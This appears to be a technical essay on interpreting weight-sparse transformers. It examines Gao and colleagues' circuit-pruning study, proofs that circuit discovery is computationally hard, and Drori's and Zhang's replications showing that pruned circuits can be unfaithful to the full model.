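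The larger watering network has readable parts but can't be read as a whole. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* similarly notes that if a model has enough simple rules, nobody can work out its decision in their head. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, since large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

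It is less obvious that a network can be easy to compute and still have parts that make no sense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's levels as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. But here is another watering network with five nonzero weights:

h₁ = σ(x₁ + 5x₃)

h₂ = σ(5x₃)

y = h₁ − h₂

With a dryness of 8 and 6 hours of sunshine, h₁ = 38, h₂ = 30 and y = 8. The sunshine always cancels out, so the output is the dryness of the soil. Anyone can compute this in seconds, and the circuit is as small as the first network's. But h₁ is dryness plus five times the hours of sunshine, which means nothing to a gardener.

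The other tests can miss that the network as a whole ignores sunshine. Deleting the weight from x₃ to h₁ changes the output whenever the sun shines, so if the sun shines no more than half the time, "matters on sunny days" would pass as a description of the weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. An attribution interface would report a contribution of −30 from h₂, which would correctly predict that setting h₂ to zero raises the output by 30. But a reader could easily infer that the network gives plants less water on sunny days, which is false.

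Trained networks show a milder form of the problem. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits, especially those for more complex tasks, still spread concepts across several nodes that also do other jobs. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, so knowing only when such a node is on doesn't fully explain it. They call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability and admit that compact circuits for particular tasks don't fully capture the intuitive notion. Reading some of the circuits by hand pointed them to a stronger notion of human understanding, which they suggest turning into a better metric.

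The length of a model's shortest description may be a better metric. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability in terms of a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and compares this to description length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) combines an explanation's complexity with its faithfulness, and proposes restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. The network in which sunshine cancels would count as simple under this approach, because it reduces to y = x₁, which has a single weight.

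Description length works less well as a test of whether a person can read a large network. Suppose a network has 50 million possible weights and only one in a thousand is nonzero, as in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Recording the position of each of the 50,000 nonzero weights in 26 bits and its value in 16 takes about 260 kilobytes, compared with 100 megabytes for a dense network of the same shape. That is nearly 400 times shorter, but it is still the length of a short novel and consists entirely of numbers. Gauderis and colleagues derive a criterion under which compressing a model guarantees more concise explanations that are better aligned with human understanding. Without such a criterion, the shortest description might well use quantities that have no names.

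### Legible to whom

Several of these definitions depend on who is reading. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is. Researchers have usually classified readers by their expertise or by their role, such as building a model, trying to break it or using its results. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) finds both schemes too crude. An auditor, for example, might want as much detail as a model's developer but lack the developer's technical knowledge.

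Whether a network is simulatable depends only partly on the reader. A specialist multiplies faster than a layperson and makes fewer mistakes, but Lipton expects the limits of human cognition to keep disagreement about "reasonable" time within several orders of magnitude. A network with 50,000 weights is four orders of magnitude larger than one with 5, so the two readers would probably agree on whether each is simulatable.

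Decomposability has no such limit. A neuron that responds to text following a single quotation mark in Python code may make sense to a programmer and mean nothing to someone who has never programmed. For Madsen and colleagues, the reader is a domain expert with enough context to recognise whether a concept is present in a text. By contrast, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* treats interpretability as independent of domain knowledge. On that view, learning to program doesn't make a network of neurons that respond to code any more interpretable.

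A specialist with a computer can step through any network, including the largest dense ones, by running it. Every network then counts as simulatable, so simulatability is a useful test of legibility only if the reader works by hand.

For the other definitions, the specialist can use software without making the test trivial. Besides searching text, the specialist can run a short program that deletes a weight and retests the network on thousands of sentences. Both tools are transparent, but neither provides the description the specialist wants to test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use a language model to write their descriptions, and the share of weights that pass varies by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which one they use. Sparse networks did better than dense ones with all four language models they tried, so that comparison is more reliable than the percentages. Still, whether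 a particular weight counts as interpretable depends partly on how well an opaque tool describes it.

The claim that sparse networks need no opaque tools is most worth testing when the reader is a specialist who has transparent software and wants to know what the parts mean. If reading a network meant simulating it by hand, the claim would already fail at 50,000 weights. It also fails for laypeople as soon as the parts stand for things they don't know about, because they would have to take the specialist's descriptions on trust.

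## Finding a circuit inside a sparse network

Before specialists can work out what a network's parts mean, they have to find the parts that matter for the behaviour they are studying. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for weight-sparse transformers in a study released in November 2025 and published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They trained the networks, ran an automatic search for the circuit behind each of 20 behaviours, and read three circuits by hand.

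### Training with few connections

The models closely resemble GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but they were trained only on Python. Their training data is about 35 billion tokens of code written by other OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code.

Training starts with a dense network. At each step, the optimiser updates every weight. The training program then keeps a set number of entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two entries from a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 would leave 0.9 and −0.7. A deleted connection can return, because the optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed entries, and a large enough update will bring one back in place of another weight.

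The number of weights allowed to be nonzero shrinks steadily, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. The program also avoids leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons go permanently silent. Gao and colleagues suspect that this rule keeps some unneeded neurons active. If so, anyone studying the network will find neurons that have connections but no useful function.

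The models' activations are also mildly sparse. Wherever the network computes a set of activations, it keeps the quarter with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

One component, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, stays completely dense. It adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens often follow each other. Although the table has about 4.2 million entries, it is easy to read because each entry concerns one pair of tokens, so a component can be readable without being sparse.

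OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that bigger, sparser models could be more capable and have simpler circuits. In a model of fixed size, however, removing more weights shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves prediction and shrinks the circuits. Longer training improves prediction but generally makes the circuits larger.

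### The tasks and the search

In one of the 20 two-choice Python tasks, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and the two versions of each example differ only in the opening mark. In another, it must choose whether to follow a variable with ".add", which suits a set, or "+=", which suits a string. Others test whether the model can tell a "for" loop from a "while" loop, or a list from a dictionary.

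To find the circuit for a task, the search puts a switch on every node. Let xᵢ be the activation of node i on the current input and μᵢ its average over the training text. The search replaces the activation with

xᵢ′ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)μᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. An adjustable number τᵢ, between −1 and 1, controls the switch, which is on when τᵢ is above zero. Each switch has the same setting for every example and every token position, so the search returns one circuit for the whole task.

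The search has to learn good values for τᵢ, but gradient descent, the usual method, doesn't work on a hard switch. If τᵢ is −0.3, moving it to −0.29 leaves the switch off and the output unchanged, so the slope is zero and doesn't show whether switching the node on would help. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient. They run the network with the hard switches but calculate the slopes as if each switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. These slopes are approximate, but they give the search a direction in which to move each τᵢ.

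The quantity that the search tries to minimise is

task loss + λ × (number of nodes switched on)

where λ is the price of keeping a node. With λ = 0.0001, the value from which tuning starts, it pays to drop a node if doing so raises the task loss by less than 0.0001. After this stage, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit's loss is exactly the target of 0.15. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores, because pruned models are often over- or underconfident. Gao and colleagues say they are unsure whether this last correction is justified in general.

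The outcome depends heavily on eight settings, including λ and the learning rate. An automatic tuner chooses them for each combination of model and task using 256 pruning runs, or 5,120 runs per model across all 20 tasks. Results are generally poor in the early runs and much better in the later ones. "The smallest circuit" for a task therefore means the smallest one that the tuned search found.

The tuning makes it even harder to explain why each node is in the circuit, because the choice now depends on the tuner's settings as well as on the other switches. A reader also cannot assume that the circuit needs every node, since the search often leaves in nodes that it could have removed.

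Gao and colleagues found that learned switches gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than a simpler search that would be easier to justify. The simpler search uses the gradient to estimate how much each node affects the task, then keeps the nodes with the highest scores.

### Circuits one sixteenth the size

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicted the training text about equally well, and pruned both the same way. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in the sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model. The ratio was about the same for every target loss they set.

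Part of this gap comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes but not individual edges, so an edge counts whenever the nodes at both ends remain. If five channels feed four neurons, a dense network has 20 edges between them, whereas a sparse one might have six. The sparse model would therefore have fewer edges even if both models needed the same number of nodes. The result is still meaningful because a reader has fewer connections to follow, but the 16-fold figure doesn't mean that the sparse model uses one sixteenth as many neurons.

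Both numbers are also upper limits, since either model might contain a smaller circuit that the search missed. If the search misses more in dense models, the true gap is smaller.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the tasks dropped severely. By these tests the circuits are sufficient and necessary, but a later replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, casts doubt on whether such circuits reflect what the full model does.

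### How the network closes a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues read by hand has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the input is the code `print("hello`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')` to finish it. The model treats an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as a single token, so let the three tokens be `print`, `("` and `hello`. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the circuit works in four steps:

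1. The encoding of the token `("` sets one residual channel, and the encoding of `('` would set another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other classifies the quote, and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Each neuron writes its result to a residual channel of its own.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's channel as its key and the classifier's channel as its value. The query at the final position is always about the same positive number, so the score is high only where there is a quotation mark. The head therefore copies the type of the mark to the final position.
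4. A positive result there favours `")` and a negative result favours `')`.

In a made-up example of the attention step, the detector is 1 on `("` and 0 on the other two tokens, the classifier is 1 on `("`, and the query is 5. The scores for the three tokens are 0, 5 and 0. To turn scores into proportions, the head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The quotation mark gets 148/150, or about 99%, so the final position receives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the model outputs a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the classifier would have been −1 and the result −0.99.

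The published totals of 12 nodes and nine edges fit this account. Four edges run from the two original quote channels to the two neurons, two from the neurons to the channels they write to, two from those channels to the key and the value, and one from the value to the output channel. The query has no incoming edge because it's treated as constant. The 12 nodes are the two neurons, the query, key and value channels, four points where a layer reads a residual channel, and three where a layer writes to one.

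Treating the query as constant is a simplification. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value across all the training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. They describe the first increase as small by comparison, but it is more than a sixth of the second, so the query probably does a little more elsewhere than this description covers.

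### Counting brackets and remembering types

In the second task, the model must decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An opening bracket's encoding sets three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up to detect opening brackets. The attention head that contains this channel gives every position nearly the same score, so it averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. It writes the average to a residual channel, where a larger number means deeper nesting.

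A head in layer 4 then turns this number into a yes-or-no signal. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant that takes a share of the attention without passing on any information. The depth channel supplies the head's query. In a flat list, the query is small, so the sink gets nearly all the attention and the head contributes almost nothing. In a nested list, the query is large enough to outweigh the sink, and the head's output favours two brackets.

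If this account is right, the model should close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. Suppose the threshold is an average of 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so it should close just one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model fails on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. They also made the unpruned model close two brackets at the end of a flat list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Correctly predicting a surprising failure is much better evidence for the account than fitting the examples used to find the circuit.

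The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. When the code contains `current = set()`, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the position of `set()`. When `current` appears again later, a head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key, so the later position attends to the `set()` position and the head copies from it the information that the variable is a set. Gao and colleagues inferred this algorithm by inspecting the circuit and present it as a partial explanation.

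OpenAI has released the weights of the model that contains the bracket and variable circuits as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so anyone can try to retrace those circuits.

### Tracing a circuit without pruning

Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to read sparse networks without tasks or pruning, by first matching nodes to concepts and then following the edges to find circuits. To judge how realistic this is, they counted all the edges that join each circuit's main components to the rest of the network, including edges the circuit doesn't use.

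| Circuit | Components | Edges to the rest of the network | Edges per component | Gao and colleagues' view of tracing it without task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | about 10 | Optimistic that it is possible |
| Variable types | 7 | 100 | about 14 | May be difficult |
| Counting brackets, main components | 6 | 283 | about 47 | Likely to be difficult |
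| Counting brackets, with the parts left out of the account | 65 | 1,500 | about 23 | Likely to be difficult |

The parts left out of the bracket account are 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

Even the figure of 41 understates the difficulty, because Gao and colleagues counted these edges after pruning had identified the four relevant components. Without pruning, a reader would have to start from the closing quotation mark and work backwards. If each component had five possible predecessors, there would be 5³ = 125 possible paths through three components. With 24 predecessors each, about half of the 47 edges per component in the bracket circuit, there would be nearly 14,000. These rough estimates exclude the additional routes that arise because several layers can write to the same residual channel.

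The reader also can't tell from the list of edges which connections matter for a given behaviour. An edge with a large weight has no effect on inputs for which the node it comes from is inactive, and two strong edges into the same neuron may cancel out. To find out, the reader has to run the network on examples of the behaviour and see what changes when they switch nodes off, which is circuit pruning by hand. Sparse weights can still reduce the number of nodes worth trying.

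### A day's work for each circuit

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took roughly one researcher-day. At this rate, one researcher would need about a working month for all 20 tasks, if the other 17 were no harder.

The researchers spent part of the day removing nodes that remained after the search but had almost no effect on the task loss. They also checked their descriptions of individual nodes by activation patching, which means replacing a node's activation with its value on a different input and seeing whether the output changes as expected from the description.

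The bracket circuit needed more delicate editing. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the channel that holds the nesting depth, and their contributions rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues concluded that layer 3 only amplifies layer 2, so they ablated layer 3 and scaled up layer 2's contribution to compensate. They also rescaled another node so they could leave out the final MLP.

Rescaling can make a circuit look simpler than it is. Merging the two layers would hide any slight difference in the information they carry, and Gao and colleagues warn that it can conceal superposition. They therefore replaced layer 3's contribution to the channel with a fixed multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant, and measured the effect on all the training text. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. By this measure, a copy of layer 2 reproduces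 more than four fifths of what layer 3 contributes to the channel. The rest may be noise or something the description misses.

Removing nodes by hand makes the result easier to justify than the search alone does. If a researcher removes a node and the task loss stays the same, they have a reason to leave it out that doesn't depend on the tuner. But they test only the nodes the search kept, so they would miss a second circuit among the discarded nodes.

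### Why no program can promise the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give strong reasons to doubt that a better program could replace both the tuned search and the tidying. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat finding a circuit as a mathematical problem whose difficulty they can prove.

In the most basic version, the program receives a network M, a single input x and a size limit u. It has to find a set C of at most u neurons that gives the same output by itself:

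C(x) = M(x) and |C| ≤ u

A network with only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, sets of neurons, which is far too many to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is therefore easy to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

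The circuits in sparse networks are small, but even small circuits can be hard to find. There are about 2 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 12 nodes from 10,000, far too many to try. A method whose running time grew exponentially only with the size of the circuit might take, say, 2¹² × 10,000 steps, or about 41 million, which a computer can do easily. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for the problem. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help either.

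Even if an approximate answer is acceptable, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then requires ruling out a mismatch on all of them.

How quickly a program can find a circuit depends on how small the circuit has to be. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with the six-node toy network in which v₁ alone reproduces the output x₂.

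| Grade | Requirement for a circuit that works | Example in the toy network | Difficulty of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | All six nodes | About 20 checks for a million nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to the order of 10¹² checks for a million nodes |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | NP-complete with a size limit, for one input; open without a limit |
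| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works anywhere in the network | v₁ | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |

Quasi-minimal circuits are quick to find because a program can search for them by repeated halving. The program puts the nodes in some order and looks for a point at which removing them in that order breaks the network. Such a point must exist because the network works with no nodes removed and fails with all of them removed. The program tests the halfway point, narrows the search to the half in which the change happens, and repeats. After about 20 tests on a million nodes, it finds a node whose removal breaks a circuit that worked until then. But the search does not show whether the other nodes in that circuit are needed, and many of them may be useless.

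This may explain some of the problems with existing tools. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular method, which removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. They would therefore expect leftover nodes and results that vary with the task and settings. The learned switches work differently, but they also run fast and leave nodes behind.

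These proofs don't settle whether small circuits are hard to find in sparse networks. They concern the worst case, and the search may be much easier in trained networks. They also mostly require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, whereas Gao and colleagues accept a certain loss. Adolfi and colleagues check whether limits on depth, weight size, circuit size and several other quantities make the search easier, but they don't consider a limit on the number of connections per neuron. Such a limit might make small circuits provably easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow that real networks might have a structure that helps, but they thought the evidence was against it when they published, which was before the weight-sparse transformers appeared.

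A person following edges by hand can find a circuit that works, and so can a program, but until someone proves it, neither can guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or the only one.

### Making dense weights sparse afterwards

Training a sparse model from scratch is expensive, and there may be a cheaper way to get small circuits. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary dense model and rewrite each of its weight matrices W as the product of two sparse ones:

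W ≈ AB

This places a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and its outputs. The nonzero entries in column i of A show which inputs unit i reads, and those in row i of B show which outputs it writes to. Since most entries are zero, each unit has few connections. Finding the best sparse A and B is itself NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method that improves one matrix at a time while holding the other fixed.

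The researchers still have to search for the circuit. For each task, they use gradients to estimate each unit's effect on the answer, keep the units with the highest scores, and replace the activations of the rest with their averages. This method is easier to follow than learning switches that turn units on or off, because each unit's score doesn't depend on which other units are kept. But it may miss smaller circuits, judging by Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods.

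Yan and colleagues also split one matrix of GPT-2 Small exactly into two dense ones, to check that the sparse connections made the difference and not just the extra row of units. The resulting circuits needed more edges than the sparse ones for the same performance.

They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million. Small errors in the 48 matrices added up, and the rewritten model's loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model trained from scratch. The rewriting and further training used about 21 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the other model from scratch.

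On two of four tasks, the two models needed broadly similar numbers of edges. On the other two, removing the selected circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, whereas removing the circuit from the rewritten model hurt performance, as it should.

This is weak evidence against training sparse models from scratch. Only about 68% of the comparison model's weights were zero, versus 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues had also turned off activation sparsity in the comparison model, and they selected its circuits using gradient-based scores rather than learned switches.

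Like a replacement model, the rewritten matrices only approximate the original, and sparse training avoids this problem. The further training narrows the gap in prediction, but it optimizes the rewritten model to predict text well, not to compute its answers the way the original does.

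## Whether the circuit found is the one the model uses

A small, readable circuit pruned from a sparse model may also be an artefact of the search, because a set of nodes can score well without working the way the full model does.

### Sufficiency, necessity and prediction

Gao and colleagues base their claim that the circuits are sufficient and necessary on two opposite tests. Let V be all the nodes in the network, C the nodes in the circuit, and L(S) the loss on the task when the nodes in S work normally and the rest stay at their averages. Then the circuit is

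sufficient if L(C) is low, and

necessary if L(V∖C), the loss of the network without the circuit, is high.

A low L(C) is weak evidence by itself that the model uses the circuit, because the search optimized for it. A high L(V∖C) is better evidence, since the search did not optimize for that. Removing the larger and more accurate circuits did slightly more damage.

But a circuit can pass the tests for both sufficiency and necessity and still be incomplete. Suppose a network has two separate routes for carrying the type of quotation mark to the end of a string, and both start from the same residual channel. A circuit with that channel and only one of the routes would be sufficient. It would also look necessary, because ablating the shared channel cuts off both routes. Someone reading the circuit would not learn that the other route exists.

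The tests can disagree if the routes share less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports this for a model of simple children's stories, where it tested circuits of up to 50 neurons on 16 prompts. With 20 neurons, the circuits gave the target word an average of 101% of its probability in the full model. The figure can exceed 100% because neurons outside the circuit may lower the word's probability. Ablating the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less for 11 of the 16 prompts. For some others, such as those ending in "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the word kept much of its probability when the circuit was ablated. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways that support the same word.

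Gao and colleagues' best evidence that the model uses the bracket circuit is that they could use the circuit to predict the model's failure on long nested lists. The unpruned model's failures closely followed the activation of the channel that stores the bracket detector's average. This result came from the full network on inputs unlike those used for pruning, so the search for the circuit did not produce it.

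Dense models fail similarly, but their failures are harder to interpret. They may count brackets in the same way, or small models may find long lists difficult for other reasons. The sparse model's failure is evidence for this circuit because it is linked to one particular channel. It supports the averaging step more than the rest of the account, and Gao and colleagues report no comparable prediction for the string and variable circuits.

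### A circuit for a nonsense task

Jacob Drori's 2026 replication, done on a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, gives the strongest reasons for doubt. Drori trained weight-sparse transformers on short English stories instead of Python and pruned them on three tasks. In the first, the model continues a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In the second, which involves two people, it chooses between "him" and "her". In the third, it predicts whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

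The main result mostly held up. For both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. For punctuation, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, so Drori then asked whether they were faithful.

One test replaced the right answers in the pronoun task with nonsensical ones, so that the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the target word. For the real task, about 10 nodes were enough for a similar loss.

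So the search needs more nodes for a rule that the model never learned, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who saw only that circuit would have no reason to doubt it. The search can find such a circuit because a network with 10,000 nodes contains about 4 × 10⁸⁷ sets of 30, and a task built from ten first names does little to narrow them down.

In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues searched networks with random, untrained weights and found subnetworks that were already good at recognising images. Selecting the right subnetwork was enough, without training its weights. The better-known lottery ticket hypothesis makes the weaker claim that a random network contains small subnetworks that can be trained to match the whole. A search over the nodes of a trained model is also a kind of training, and what it learns ends up in the choice of nodes.

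### Nodes that change their role

Drori also compared the internal workings of the circuits with those of the full models. One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word back to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. It still works because the circuit's value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. If a female name produces a value of 1 and the other seven words in a sentence produce 0, the head passes on an average of 1/8, a weak signal that still favors the right pronoun.

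Looking for the name is an important part of what the full model does, but pruning removed it. A person who read this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model works without this step.

Some nodes respond to different things in the pruned network than in the full model. In a circuit for the two-person task, one node is positive at the last word if the first person is female and negative if the first person is male, and it lowers the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, the node's activation at that position doesn't depend on the first person. Another node identifies questions in the pruned network but not in the full model. Labels based on the circuit would therefore be wrong for these nodes in the full model.

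This fault is fairly easy to catch by running the unpruned network and looking at the same node. Gao and colleagues did this kind of check on the string circuit and found that only some of its nodes kept their meaning across all the training text.

### Seventy-seven circuits that met the target

The two-person task allowed a more direct comparison. The prompts resemble "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation is "him", the pronoun for the first person named. In all of Drori's pruning prompts, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers only if both people have the same gender. After "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged", the second rule wrongly gives "her".

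The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same. A model that relied on the opposite-gender rule would have scored close to zero on the same-gender prompts, so this one must have relied mostly on the first name. (The small drop might mean that the second name has some influence too.)

Drori then ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the switches and the order of the data. Seventy-seven runs reached a loss of 0.15, the target Gao and colleagues use. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Those circuits followed a rule that the full model mostly doesn't follow, and this didn't show in their scores on the pruning task.

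Friedman and colleagues warned in 2024 that a simplified version of a model can match the original on the data used to build it but behave differently on other data.

### What the replication leaves standing

These results may not apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues read by hand. Drori mostly used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori later suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The 100 runs also shared one set of tuned search settings, which may have been unlucky. Finally, the bracket circuit correctly predicted failures in its full model, which the bad pronoun circuits could not do.

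Mean ablation does not remove the problem, though. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) used it on image classifiers and searched for circuits that assign pictures of one class to an unrelated class. The resulting circuits did so for 92.9% of new pictures, although the model follows no such rule. To fix this, Zhang scored circuits against the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so that behaviour the model lacks does not raise a circuit's score.

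Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The effects of pruning and sparse training are hard to separate, because the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits depends on circuits that a pruning search found. Drori suggests modifying the search to find faithful circuits and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller ones. Until someone does this, the 16-fold difference is between the sizes of the smallest circuits that can perform the tasks, which may not be the circuits the models use.

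### How normalisation can flatter a small circuit

One cause of the trouble lies in a routine step that the account of transformers above left out. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the network rescales the stream to a standard size. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, it divides each of the n channels by the stream's root mean square:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ / s, where s = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

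This keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. It also makes a weak signal strong if the signals around it disappear.

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 0.2 in the direction that favours the right word, for a total of 2, and the stream's root mean square is 4. After rescaling, the signal is 2/4 = 0.5. If a circuit keeps only two of these nodes, for a total of 0.4, and ablating the rest of the network shrinks the root mean square to 0.5, the signal becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The circuit then favours the right word more strongly than the full model does, even though it has lost four fifths of the nodes' contribution.

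Drori found that pruning shrinks the stream before the final rescaling. This is easy to understand with zero ablation, but mean ablation can also shrink the stream, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The correction that Gao and colleagues apply to a circuit's final scores gives a weak signal another way to affect the result.

The obvious fix is to freeze the scales by running the full model first, recording s at each rescaling, and making the circuit divide by the same numbers. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 0.4/4 = 0.1. When Drori tried this, it took much larger circuits to reach a given loss, so the earlier ones had depended on the loophole. On same-gender prompts, freezing also made the circuits behave more like the model in the larger model Drori tested, but less like it in the smaller one. The latter result surprised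 Drori and suggests that normalisation is only part of the problem.

Freezing can also fail during the search. When Zhang tried it, some activations grew far beyond the recorded scale, the calculation overflowed, and nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang instead divided by the larger of the full model's scale and the circuit's own. This clamp keeps weak signals from being amplified and avoids the overflow.

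### Testing the nodes left out

Ablating everything outside a circuit at once can also hide the effects of nodes that the circuit leaves out. Suppose that three such nodes change the score for "she" by +4, −3 and −1, compared with their average values. If the search ablates all three, the changes cancel out and the nodes seem irrelevant. Ablating only the first would shift the score by 4, and ablating any other one or two of them would also change it.

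Researchers who break networks' weights down into simple components have proposed testing a circuit by ablating random subsets of the nodes it excludes. A stronger, adversarial version searches for the subset whose ablation does the most harm. This search has to be restricted, because it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on individual inputs. One option is to require a single subset for a whole batch of examples. These researchers use random and adversarial ablation to train their own decompositions, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Drori report trying these tests on weight-sparse circuits.

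An adversary may well be opaque, but if it finds a subset whose ablation makes the circuit fail, anyone can repeat the ablation and check the result. If it finds none, the reader has to trust that the search was thorough.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter standard. As Gao and colleagues describe it, it makes two demands on an explanation:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
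2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value that it takes in ordinary text must not affect performance.

In the string circuit, for example, one neuron is positive for a double quotation mark. If only its sign matters, replacing its value on one double-quoted string with its value on another should not change the model's output. If some other neuron is irrelevant, giving it the value it had in an unrelated program should not change the output either.

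Mean ablation meets only a weak form of the second demand. A neuron that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half averages 0, so a circuit may work when mean ablation fixes the neuron at 0 but fail when the neuron is −1. Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that in early experiments the second demand alone was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

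They also tested something close to the first demand. They restricted each node in a circuit to two values, one low and one high, and measured how well the circuit still did the task. This often worked, but the results were noisy and some nodes did not fit two values well. For instance, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

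Gao and colleagues nevertheless defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise. Fixing nodes at their averages can push the network into states that never occur in ordinary use, but they expect this to hurt a circuit's performance far more often than it helps. Drori's nonsense task shows that a search can find cases where such states help, at least with zero ablation.

They also prefer it to activation patching for finding circuits. Activation patching replaces the values of excluded nodes with their values from a paired example. In the variable task, both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so patching never disturbs the part of the network that copies the name, and the search can leave this part out without penalty. Circuits found by patching scored well in early experiments but looked unsatisfying. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is promising but may be too strict.

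### Many circuits for one behaviour

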